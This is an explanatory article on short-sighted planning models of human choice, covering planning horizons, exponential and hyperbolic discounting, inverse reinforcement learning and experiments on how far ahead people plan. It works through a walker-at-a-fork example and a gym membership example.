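# Short-sighted planning as a model of human choice, and what it does to inferred preferences

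## What is a short-sighted planner?

A short-sighted planner is a model of a decision-maker who weighs the consequences of an action only a few steps ahead and ignores or guesses at what comes later. Psychologists use such models to describe how people think through a sequence of moves, economists use closely related models to describe impatience, and computer scientists build short-sighted planners into game-playing programs that cannot search to the end of the game. The models also matter for inferring what people value from what they do. Such an inference requires an account of how people get from preferences to choices, and how far ahead they look is a large part of that account.

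Suppose a walker stands at a fork. The left path leads to a near reward, N, two steps away, and the right path leads to a far reward, F, five steps away. The paths never rejoin, so she can have only one reward. N is worth 4 to her and F is worth 10. If she goes left, an onlooker might think that she did not look far enough ahead to notice F, that she noticed it but did not care to wait, or that she went left by mistake. The onlooker may also wrongly conclude that she does not much like F.

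### States, rewards and planners

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has states (the places where the walker can stand), actions (what she can do there) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, and these numbers represent her preferences. A policy gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

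A planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use this definition in *Human irrationality*, and they count a planner as irrational if, for at least one reward function, it returns a policy that earns less on average than the best available. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call the same object a behavioural model and include the layout of the environment in it. That seems sensible, since the same preferences lead to different behaviour in different environments.

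The rational planner works out how good each state is by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · Vₙ(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words: the value of standing here is the value of the best action, and the value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the value of wherever it leads, averaged over the places it might lead. (The value of a particular action, before taking the maximum, has its own symbol, Q(s, a).) The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the future by the same proportion at every step.

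The calculation starts from V₀ = 0 everywhere. The first update adds immediate rewards to the values, and each further update includes rewards one step further into the future. If the walker collects a reward with the action she takes on reaching it, and the reward for her current action has a delay of 0, then from the fork N has a delay of 2 and F a delay of 5. The value at the fork therefore first includes N after the third update and F after the sixth. A rational planner keeps updating until the values settle, but one who stops after the fourth update chooses at the fork without taking F into account.

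### Three ways to shorten the view

Stopping early, lowering γ, and changing the shape of the discounting are three ways to make a planner short-sighted. All three can be described by a discount function d(t), which gives the weight of a reward at delay t. The planner then maximises the sum of d(t) · rₜ over time.

A planner who stops early counts rewards in full up to a delay of h, the planning horizon, and ignores later ones, so d(t) = 1 if t ≤ h, and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate call this bounded planning. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses the same definition to model a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee, with a horizon of 0 for players who think only of the current exchange, 2 for those who think a little ahead, and 7 for those who think far ahead.

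Other authors count the rewards inside the window, which gives a number one higher. When Chan and colleagues set h = 1, their planner cares only about the immediate reward, which is a horizon of 0 on the convention above. Their simulated drivers with horizons of 3, 5 and 7 would have horizons of 2, 4 and 6 on that convention. The difference matters only when someone compares a horizon with a delay, because it can then determine whether the reward falls inside the window.

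A walker with a horizon of 3 sees 4 on the left and nothing on the right, and goes left. With a horizon of 5 she sees 4 and 10, and goes right. (A horizon of 2 or 4 also sends her left. With a horizon of 0 or 1 she sees nothing on either side and might as well toss a coin.)

The planner's window moves forward with her. Engineers call this procedure model predictive control: plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first, discard the rest and plan again. Someone who knows that the world ends on Friday also ignores everything after some point, but that point stays fixed. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent that can cash in or wait at each step, with the payment for cashing in rising from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent sees only the present step and the next one. Waiting one step always looks better than cashing in now, so it waits forever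 and collects nothing, the worst possible outcome. An agent that discounts by γ = 0.9 per step cashes in at the third opportunity, because after that the payment grows too slowly to make up for the discount. Lattimore and Hutter add that programs for games like chess routinely use fixed-depth search and seldom seem to have this problem, presumably because few games have rewards arranged in this way.

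Lowering γ gives exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ. Every reward keeps some weight, but distant ones soon count for almost nothing. Lattimore and Hutter mention that γ can be read as a chance of survival, so that the planner acts as if it had a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and did not care what happened afterwards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the delay within which all but a fraction ε of the total weight falls. For exponential discounting, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With ε at 5 per cent, the effective horizon is 5 steps for γ = 0.5, 29 for γ = 0.9 and 299 for γ = 0.99.

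The translation is only approximate, though. At the fork, the exponential walker goes right if 10γ⁵ exceeds 4γ², that is, if γ is above about 0.74. With γ = 0.7 she goes left, like the walker with a horizon of 3. If F rises from 10 to 12, the exponential walker goes right, but the walker with a horizon of 3 still goes left, and would even if F were worth 1,000. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that a lower γ gives later rewards less weight but still counts all of them, whereas a limited horizon leaves out any reward beyond it.

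As a planner's view gets shorter, its choice can also switch from one option to another and back again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls back to zero at γ = 1. Only planners between the two extremes take the branch, because a very impatient planner does not care about the 50 and for a very patient one the later loss cancels it.

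The third form, hyperbolic discounting, has d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The weight falls steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that. Many psychologists favour this form as a description of people, mainly because it allows preference reversals, in which someone switches from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one only because time has passed.

At this fork the hyperbolic walker goes right whatever her k, because 10/(1 + 5k) is always greater than 4/(1 + 2k). Multiplying out gives 10 + 20k against 4 + 20k. This is an accident of the numbers, but it means that her choice at the fork doesn't show how impatient she is.

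| Planner | Weight of N (delay 2) | Weight of F (delay 5) | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, h = 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | near |
| Window, h = 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | far |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 1.96 | 1.68 | near |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 3.24 | 5.90 | far |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.67 | far |

Of the three, only exponential discounting fits the Bellman update. Under it, tomorrow's problem is today's problem multiplied by γ, so one set of values works for every step. Skalse and Abate point out that no such step-by-step equation exists in general for other discount functions. For the hyperbolic case, Chan and colleagues borrow a modified update that divides r + V by 1 + kV. For a single reward of size r at delay t, this gives r/(1 + krt), which is hyperbolic in the delay. But larger rewards fade faster,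 so the result agrees with the definition above only when r = 1. With k = 1, the left branch of the fork is worth 4/9 and the right branch 10/51, so the walker goes left. Under the definition above, with the same k, she would go right.

### Guessing at what lies beyond the window

So far the short-sighted walker has treated everything past her window as worth nothing. Few people are like that on a road they know. A chess player who thinks three moves ahead does not suppose that the game stops there; she looks at the position she would reach and judges whether it is a good one. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, use this very case to explain the idea: add up the rewards that explicit simulation predicts, then add a rough estimate of what the remaining future is worth. In the notation used so far,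 a planner with horizon h values a course of action at

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰrₕ + γʰ⁺¹ · V̂(sₕ₊₁)

where V̂, the estimate, may come from a rule of thumb (count the pieces on the board) or from experience. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call the second version "plan-until-habit". The planner remembers roughly how well things turned out after being in a given spot, and uses that figure in place of further thought.

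They wanted the extra term because a model that ignored everything beyond its planning window could not have described their participants' choices. In their task, people made two choices in a row, and any reward came at the third stage. Someone who looked only one stage ahead would have valued both first choices at zero and picked between them at random, which the thirty participants did not do. How deeply people actually plan is a separate question.

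Suppose the walker has such a memory, still has a horizon of 3, and doesn't discount. On her first visit she goes left because the memory is empty. If she strays to the right a few times, or somebody takes her there, she learns that the spot four steps along that path is usually followed by something worth 10. From then on she simulates four actions with no reward, adds the remembered 10, compares the total with 4, and goes right. An onlooker would think her horizon was 5 or more.

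Her short-sightedness shows when the rewards change. Suppose F shrinks from 10 to 1, and each trip moves the remembered figure halfway towards what the trip brought. After one disappointing trip the memory stands at 5.5, which is still more than 4, so she goes right again. After the second it stands at 3.25, and she goes left. A walker with a horizon of 5 who knew of the change would have gone left immediately. Sezener and colleagues note that habits of this kind take many trials to form and mislead whenever the surroundings change. Their remedy is to think further ahead. If the estimate has variance σ², a planner who simulates two rewards before relying on it has a total variance of γ⁴σ², and one who simulates three has γ⁶σ². For γ = 0.9, the third simulated reward lowers the variance from 0.66σ² to 0.53σ², but it takes extra time and effort.

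A short-sighted planner may have no estimate of what lies past its planning window, or it may have one learned from experience, which is accurate where the planner has been before and outdated or missing elsewhere. Kim and colleagues build their planners the second way, with a learned estimate for each depth.

### From choices back to preferences

A planner turns preferences into behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes methods that look for rewards under which the behaviour is nearly optimal from Bayesian inverse planning, which treats the behaviour as the output of a possibly limited planner and inverts that planner. Skalse and Abate use "inverse reinforcement learning" more broadly, for any method that assumes a model of how rewards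 produce behaviour and uses it to infer rewards from behaviour.

The Bayesian version is the easiest to follow. The observer begins with a list of candidate reward functions θ and a prior probability P(θ) for each, watches a stretch of behaviour ξ, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(ξ | θ′) · P(θ′)

with the sum running over all the candidates θ′. The planner enters through P(ξ | θ), the probability that a person with those preferences would have behaved like that. If the assumed planner never makes mistakes, this probability is often exactly zero, and a single slip by the walker would rule out her true preferences for good. Observers therefore allow for noise. The standard way to do so is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and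 as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best action. What matters is the gap in value: small mistakes are common and expensive ones rare.

Suppose an observer knows that N is worth 4 and thinks F is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10. Let β be 0.5, with no discounting, and let the observer assume that the walker sees both rewards. The observer then expects her to go left with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, if F is worth 10, and about 0.73 if it is worth 2. She goes left, so the observer's probability that F is worth 10 falls from 50% to about 6%. If she goes left again the next day, it falls to 0.4%. Had she gone right on the first day, it would have risen to 78%.

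The usual practice, as Kim and colleagues describe it, combines the noisy choice rule with a planner who adds up reward over the entire future, but Bayes' rule doesn't require such a planner. An observer who believes that the walker has a horizon of 3 only has to compute Q over that horizon. The right path then has a value of zero whether F is worth 2 or 10. The walker goes left with probability 0.88 in either case, so the observer's estimate stays at 50 per cent however many times she does it.

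## How far ahead do people plan?

An onlooker who sees the walker go left doesn't know how far ahead she plans or how much she likes F. Psychologists can remove the second unknown by setting the rewards themselves. If every move on a screen wins or loses a stated number of points, passing up a large win four moves away is evidence of how far ahead the player looked. Some doubt remains, because people may feel losses more strongly than gains or dislike unequal splits, but experimenters can test for these.

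Estimates of planning depth range from a single simulated step, in a task that allowed 0.7 seconds per choice, to about six moves in a board game that people had practised. There are three main explanations for the limit. People may have a fixed cap, like the h of the fixed-window planner. They may prune, abandoning some branches early and following others to the end. Or they may weigh the gain from further thought against the time and effort it takes. A cap predicts the same depth on every problem, pruning predicts different depths on different branches of one problem, and the third explanation predicts that people look further when the gain justifies the time and effort.

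### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) showed 46 volunteers six boxes on a screen and gave them two keys. From each box, the keys led to two other boxes, always the same ones. Each move won 140 or 20 points, or lost either 20 points or a larger amount, which was 70, 100 or 140 depending on the group. A move with the larger loss could lead directly to the 140-point win. Participants started in a random box and had to find the best sequence of two to eight moves. With eight moves, there were 256 possible sequences. On half the trials, participants had to commit to the whole sequence before moving.

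The simplest model assumed that people evaluated every sequence to the end. In 77% of choices, people made the move that had the higher value under this model. In a better model, the search stopped with probability g after each step, and anything later was ignored. The search reaches a reward at delay t with probability (1 − g)ᵗ, so along a single path, this planner's average weights are those of an exponential discounter with γ = 1 − g.

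Huys and colleagues then gave the model two break-off probabilities, one for the step after a large loss and one for all other steps. The fit improved by more than an extra parameter would explain, and for 40 of the 46 participants the search was more likely to end after a large loss. The best model also included a learned attraction to boxes that had usually paid well, and it matched 91% of choices. (One box cost 20 points to enter and was worth entering only as a way to the big win. With a single move left, people still entered it about 40% of the time.)

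At the fork, pruning can look like a short horizon. Suppose the right-hand path has a toll of 3, three steps away. The path is still worth 10 − 3 = 7, against 4 on the left, so a walker with a horizon of 5 goes right if she considers the whole path. If she stops thinking at the toll, she values the path at −3 and goes left. An onlooker would conclude that her horizon was at most 4, and would have to revise that after seeing her go right at a fork without a toll.

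She would also go left if she planned to the end of the path but disliked losing a point more than twice as much as she liked gaining one. Her choice would then reflect her preferences. Huys and colleagues also fitted models that included this dislike of losses. In one of their examples, a loss of 100 would have to feel like a loss of 240 to have the same effect as ignoring the win that follows it. Participants weighed the largest losses only about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest wins, and pruning still improved the fit once the model allowed for this.

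Pruning didn't reduce winnings in the group with 140-point losses, because there was always an equally good route that avoided them. With 70-point losses it reduced winnings considerably, yet people's estimated tendency to prune was no weaker. Huys and colleagues therefore call pruning Pavlovian, meaning that a loss triggers it as a reflex, whether or not it makes sense to stop planning there. That seems a fair reading, though with 15 or 16 people per group the study could have missed a modest difference.

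Participants did not always stop at large losses. When a loss was worth taking, they readily took it at the start of a three-move problem, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. Participants who reported more symptoms of depression were more likely to stop at large losses but no more likely to stop elsewhere. They were all healthy volunteers with mild scores.

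### Less time, shallower plans

Keramati and colleagues gave fifteen people 2 seconds for each choice and another fifteen 0.7 seconds, over roughly 400 trials of a two-choice task. Only one of the four final places held a reward at any moment, and the reward stayed there for about five trials before moving. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time and to another one otherwise.

The unusual transitions show how deeply someone plans. Suppose the first choice leads to its usual destination, the second does not, and a reward turns up. Someone who plans both steps now wants to return to that final place, and the best route there begins with the other first choice. Someone who simulates one step and relies on habit from there on remembers only that the intermediate place turned out well, so she repeats her first choice. The strategies make these predictions for the first choice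 after a rewarded trial:

| Transitions on the last trial | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Usual, unusual | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual, usual | switch | switch | repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | repeat | switch | repeat |

The group with 2 seconds showed stronger signs of full planning, both after rewarded trials (p = 0.011) and after unrewarded ones (p = 0.027). The group under time pressure showed stronger signs of mixing one planned step with habit, but only after rewarded trials (p = 0.034, against 0.9 after unrewarded ones). In both groups, the best-fitting model combined these two strategies and left out pure habit, with more weight on the shallower strategy when time was short. A fixed limit on planning depth does not explain these results, because neither group planned at a single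 depth and the balance between strategies changed with the time available.

The two experiments gave different results about what people use in place of the part they do not simulate. Keramati and colleagues needed habit values there, whereas Huys and colleagues found that using learned values for the missing branches did not improve their model enough to justify the added complexity. This may be because every move in the six-box task won or lost points, so even a short search without habit values gave people something to compare.

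### Practice, time and injury in a board game

Both tasks are small enough that a patient person could work them out completely. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a much larger game, with about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

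Nobody can tell from a single move in such a game how far ahead the player planned, so the researchers fitted a model of the player's search. The model scores a position by counting features, such as three in a row with the fourth square free. It then extends the line of play that currently looks best, scores the new positions, and uses those scores to update the earlier ones, assuming that each side picks its best move. It drops moves that look much worse than the best one. After each round, the search stops with a fixed probability. The model also makes random errors in its scores and sometimes misses a feature. Planning depth is the number of moves in the best line of play when the search stops. Since the line includes the opponent's replies, a depth of six covers three of the player's own moves.

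Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total, and they overlooked fewer features. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The players also got faster, so longer thinking does not explain the extra depth. A sample of 1,000 users of a mobile app showed a similar rise over their first hundred games.

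Time limits had a smaller effect. When another thirty players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their planning depth rose by 0.04 of a move for each extra second, or about 0.6 of a move between the shortest limit and the longest. They did not play any better with more time. Judging by the fitted model, they also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead.

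Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, gave the same game to ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that earlier work had linked to planning. They compared these patients with eight patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and thirty healthy people of similar age. The ten patients played worse than both groups. They also planned less deeply than the other patients (p = 0.013), but the difference from the healthy group was less clear (p = 0.073, and 0.127 after adjusting for age and education). The evidence that they overlooked features was stronger (p = 0.002 and 0.001). In groups this small, the result on depth is suggestive at best. The oversights matter for the walker too, because if she fails to notice F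 two steps away, she behaves as if it lay beyond her horizon.

Holton and colleagues also report on a simpler task with two choices in a row, which 69 people completed. Neither the patients nor the healthy participants showed significant signs of planning in it. Yet signs of planning did appear in the board game, and 17 of the 18 patients who played it had done the simpler task earlier. Age may partly explain the lack of planning in the simpler task, because older people tend to plan less in it. Another possible reason is that planning earns hardly any extra reward in that task, so people who can plan have little incentive to do so.

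The figure of four to six moves depends on the model of search, and it is higher than players' own reports and some earlier estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues offer two reasons. Errors in the scores add up along a line of play, so the model's plan is firm only for the first few moves. The model also stops at random, often searching on after its decision has settled, whereas people seem to stop more sensibly. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. Where people set that threshold can't be determined from their choices alone. The effect of practice held up across a range of thresholds, so the comparison between novices and experts is more reliable than the number of moves.

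Depth is also only part of the effort of planning. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the average fitted search in the board-game data runs for 636 rounds but looks only about five moves ahead, with most of the effort going into comparing alternatives. The paper contrasts this search with a shallower one for people new to a game. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* treats the board-game model as open to refinement, and uses networks trained on a very large set of games to estimate how well any model could predict the moves.

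### Matching depth to the problem

Practice and time pressure change how deeply people plan on average. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same people also change their planning depth from one problem to the next. Participants used their phones to trace a path that had to collect every "gem" in a grid within 60 seconds without crossing the same point twice. They could undo a wrong turn. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some grids but led to a dead end on others, which required thinking up to eight gems ahead. The analysis covers the 65 participants who tried at least 80 of the 90 grids.

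The researchers simulated eight planners, which looked between one and eight gems ahead and took the shortest path they found. They ran each planner 500 times on every grid and compared the number of gems it collected before getting stuck with the number people collected before first undoing a move. At each level of difficulty, the planner that most often matched people best was the one with the minimum depth the problem required. Across all 90 grids, a planner that adjusted its depth in this way described people better than any planner with a fixed depth.

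The main evidence against a fixed planning depth comes from the easy grids, where people looked like one-gem planners when one gem was enough. The harder grids are less informative, because anyone who solves a five-gem problem without a wrong turn will look like someone who planned that far, whatever her usual depth. But when Eluchans and colleagues added random moves to their models, which improved the fit, the model that adjusted its depth no longer did better than one that always looked eight gems ahead. People may therefore plan to a fixed, large depth and make errors along the way.

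People could match their planning depth to a problem's difficulty without judging the difficulty in advance. As Eluchans and colleagues point out, they could start with a shallow plan and deepen it until they find a solution. They would need to recognize when the current plan fails, but not to weigh the effort of planning against its benefits.

### Weighing the cost of thinking

Suppose the walker at the fork has seen N and nothing on the right within three steps. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a reward worth 10 two steps further on. Finding it would improve her result by 6, so looking is worth 0.6 on average. She should look if the effort of thinking two more steps ahead, measured in the same units as the rewards, is less than 0.6. If every reward were ten times as large, she should look even if the effort were almost 6. On this account, her horizon depends partly on her reward function,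 so an observer can't treat the two as independent.

The gem task partly tests whether people choose how deeply to plan by carefully weighing effort against reward. Half of the grids offered double points, and people matched their planning depth to the difficulty in the same way whether or not the points were doubled. This result is at least as consistent with people deepening a plan until it works as with such careful weighing.

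Sezener and colleagues proposed a theory in which a trade-off between speed and accuracy determines which branches a planner follows and when it stops, but their results come from simulations. To get direct evidence, researchers have to observe the steps in people's planning. One way to do this is to hide the payoffs and record which ones people uncover.

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer, Sen and Rymon used a bargaining game to study how far ahead people plan. Two players divided $5. If the second player refused the first player's offer, she could propose a split of $2.50, and if the first player refused that, he could propose a split of $1.25. Working backwards, the first player can expect to get the whole $1.25 in the last round, so the second player can keep no more than $1.25 in the middle round. The first player therefore needs to offer her only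 about $1.25 at the start. People offered about $2.11 on average.

Such offers could reflect a sense of fairness or a failure to look ahead. The sums for the three rounds were hidden behind boxes on a computer screen, and players had to open a box to see what it held. They spent most of their time on the first sum, and on a minority of trials they never opened the boxes for later rounds, so they couldn't have reasoned back from those sums. Offers fell when people knew they were playing against a selfish computer program, so fairness mattered too. But offers fell to roughly $1.25 only after the experimenters had taught people to reason backwards.

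In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take the costs of planning into account. They turned the steps of planning into mouse clicks, then compared people's clicks with the best possible strategy given those costs and with several rules of thumb. People adapted their planning in ways that broadly matched the best strategy and did not fit any single rule. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018) had already reported that a strategy of this kind predicted people's planning better than earlier models and captured how they adjusted to different environments.

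This is the best evidence that people choose how far ahead to plan, but a click is slower and more deliberate than a thought, so people may ration clicks more carefully than they ration thinking. Callaway and colleagues also found systematic departures from the best strategy. The pruning that Huys and colleagues observed looks like another departure, since a planner who weighed the effort saved against the rewards missed should have pruned less when pruning meant missing larger rewards. However, working out when to prune also takes effort, and an easy habit of stopping at losses may be good enough in most of life. Testing this explanation would require giving people much longer experience of a setting in which pruning misses large rewards, and seeing whether they stop doing it.

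### One number per person

A model that gives each person a single h is easy to fit, and it may describe their planning adequately within one task at one pace. Applying the same h to another setting is riskier, because planning depth in these experiments changed with practice and the time limit, and probably with the difficulty of the problem. Depth also varied within a single problem, depending on what lay along each branch.

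The units differ as well. Eluchans and colleagues measure planning depth in gems, which may lie several steps apart, while the board-game estimate includes both players' moves. Estimates vary widely even within chess. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8. A modeler would have to decide what counts as one of the walker's steps before using any of these numbers as h.

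An observer can also infer the wrong preferences when a person's horizon varies. Suppose the walker has a horizon of 5 on seven days out of ten and a horizon of 3 on the other three, perhaps because she is in a hurry, and that she makes no other mistakes. She goes left on 30% of days, whereas an error-free planner with a fixed horizon would go the same way every day. An observer who assumes her horizon is always 5 has to treat the left turns as noise. Using the noisy-rational model with β = 0.5, the observer would infer that she values F at about 5.7, when she actually values it at 10.

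The observer would do better to assign a probability to each planning horizon, or to use a rule that ties planning depth to the situation. The experiments suggest that such a rule should include how much time the person has, how well she knows the environment, and whether she would have to go through something unpleasant along the way. Kim and colleagues use a rule of this kind, in which depth varies with the person's state, though they have to infer the rewards at the same time.

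## Is a short horizon the same thing as hyperbolic discounting?

A short planning horizon and hyperbolic discounting are different, though both make a person favour what is close and a single choice is often compatible with either. The difference shows when someone faces the same two rewards from various distances. As the rewards draw near, a hyperbolic discounter may switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one, while a planner with a short horizon may switch from the smaller to the larger.

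### Changes of mind on the road

The distances at the original fork are fixed, so suppose instead that a straight road leads to N, worth 4, and continues for three more steps to F, worth 10. The walker can take N and stop there, or pass it and go on to F. At each step, an onlooker asks which reward she would choose if she had to commit right then. When the delay to N is t, the delay to F is t + 3.

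An exponential discounter compares 4γᵗ with 10γᵗ⁺³. The factor γᵗ cancels, so the threshold from the fork applies at every distance. She prefers N if γ is below about 0.737 and F if it is above.

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 2 who is t steps from N values N's reward of 4 at 4/(1 + 2t), and F's reward of 10, three steps further on, at 10/(7 + 2t). Five steps from N, the values are 0.36 and 0.59, so she intends to walk on to F. One step from N, they are 1.33 and 1.11, so she takes N after all. For any k, she prefers N only when t is less than 2 − 1/k. If k is below 0.5, she never changes her mind, and however large k is, she still prefers F from two or more steps away.

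A fixed-window planner with a horizon of 3 has no preference while N is four or more steps away, because she sees neither reward. When N is one to three steps away, she sees only N and intends to take it. When she reaches N, she can also see F, which is now three steps away, so she passes up N and walks on to F.

| Steps to N | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | near | near | near | near | near | near |
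| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | far | far | far | far | far | far |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2 | far | far | far | far | near | near |
| Window, h = 3 | none | none | near | near | near | far |

All of this depends on how d(t+1)/d(t), the share of a reward's weight that survives one more step of delay, changes with t. The walker prefers F when d(t+3)/d(t), which is the product of three of these one-step ratios, is more than 4/10. For an exponential discounter, each ratio is γ. For the hyperbolic discounter with k = 2, the ratio is 1/3 at t = 0, 3/5 at t = 1 and 5/7 at t = 2, and it keeps rising towards 1. For the fixed-window planner, the ratio is 1 until an extra step pushes the reward out of view, when it drops to 0. The passage of time can only turn a preference for F into a preference for N if the ratio rises with t, and can only turn a preference for N into a preference for F if the ratio falls with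 t.

Lattimore and Hutter's agent that never cashes in has the fixed-window reversal at every step, because it always plans to wait once more. If the walker has a good estimate of what lies beyond the window, it intends to go to F all along, so there is no reversal.

Someone can also have a limited window and discount hyperbolically within it. With h = 5 and k = 2, the walker prefers N from five to three steps away, F at two steps away, and N again from one step away on. With h = 3 and k = 2, she prefers N whenever she sees anything, so an onlooker would take her for an impatient exponential discounter who never changes her mind.

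The hyperbolic walker's outcome also depends on where she has to decide. At the original fork she goes right and gets F, because she can't change paths later. On the straight road, with the same preferences and k = 2, she ends up with N.

### Strotz's theorem

A discount function is time-consistent if moving two reward streams closer or further away by the same number of steps never changes which one the planner prefers. Among discount functions that depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting has this property. Skalse and Abate credit the result to the economist Robert Strotz, who published it in 1955.

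A planner is consistent if postponing two reward streams equally never changes which one she prefers. Consider a planner whose one-step discount ratio, d(t+1)/d(t), is 0.5 at one delay and 0.8 at another. She chooses between a reward of 0.65 at that delay and a reward of 1 one step later. Where the ratio is 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.5 against 0.65, so she takes the sooner one. Where the ratio is 0.8, the later reward is worth more, so she waits. Any two different ratios allow a reversal like this, because the sooner reward can be set to a number between them. A consistent planner must therefore have the same ratio γ at every delay, which makes d(t) proportional to γᵗ. Conversely, exponential discounting is always consistent, because postponing two streams by n steps multiplies both of their values by γⁿ and preserves their order.

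The theorem covers planners who add up weighted rewards and, at every step, measure delays from that step. A fixed deadline causes no inconsistency, because it doesn't move forward with the planner.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

For an inconsistent planner, a discount function alone doesn't determine behaviour. Her behaviour also depends on what she expects her later self to do, and whether she can bind that later self. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. At the start a person can buy the membership or go home, and once she has bought it she can exercise or go home. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so at the start the three rewards have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

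At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, buying and then going home is worth −1, and going home at once is worth 0, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. Once she is in the gym, however, exercising has a delay of 0 and the benefits have a delay of 1. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home, now worth 0.

A naive planner picks the best plan at each step and assumes she will follow it. She buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would go home from the gym, concludes buying leads to −1, and doesn't buy. A resolute planner sticks to the values she had at the start, so she buys and exercises.

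| Planner | At the start | In the gym | Total, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | buys | goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home | would go home | 0 |
| Resolute | buys | exercises | 13 |

All three planners have the same reward function and the same discount function. An exponential discounter cannot buy a membership and then fail to exercise, as the naive planner does. She buys only if −1 − 16γ + 30γ² is positive, which requires γ above about 0.59, and any γ above 0.53 is enough to make her exercise once she is a member. Skalse and Abate prove in general that the three kinds of planner coincide under exponential discounting. Under other forms of discounting, their choices can differ, and a resolute planner may also have to keep track of how long ago she set out, because the right action in a given place can depend on it. Sophisticated planners may have several policies to choose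 from that are each consistent with their own forecasts, but an equal mixture of two such policies may not be consistent in this way.

A fixed-window planner doesn't pay for a gym she won't use either. With a horizon of 2 or more, she sees the benefits from the start, buys the membership and exercises. With a horizon of 1, she sees only the membership fee and the effort of exercising, so she goes home. She mistakenly turns down a membership she would have used. If somebody gave it to her, the effort (−16) and the benefit (30) would both fall within her horizon, and she would exercise.

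*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models naive and sophisticated planners as differing in one number, the delay they apply to rewards when predicting their own later choices. The naive planner counts delays from today, so when she predicts tomorrow's choice, a reward one step after tomorrow has a delay of 2. The sophisticated planner restarts the count at 0, as her later self actually will. In the paper's example, two people want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route there passes a doughnut shop. The naive planner takes the short route and ends up with doughnuts, while the sophisticated planner takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

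A detour of this kind is a precommitment, in which she takes an option away from her later self because she expects that self to choose it. People also flush cigarettes down the toilet and put savings where early withdrawal carries a penalty. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) reviews what models of such behaviour predict. Precommitment should be most attractive when the later reward is much larger and much later than the sooner one. The most impatient people should want it most, provided the offer comes long enough before the temptation, whereas patient people should be fairly indifferent to it. The predictions also depend heavily on the exact shape of the discount curve. For two people whose best-fitting values of k are nearly equal, the paper predicts from their measured curves that one would avoid precommitment and the other would seek it, because the curves differ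 at long delays. A fitted k may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone will keep her plans.

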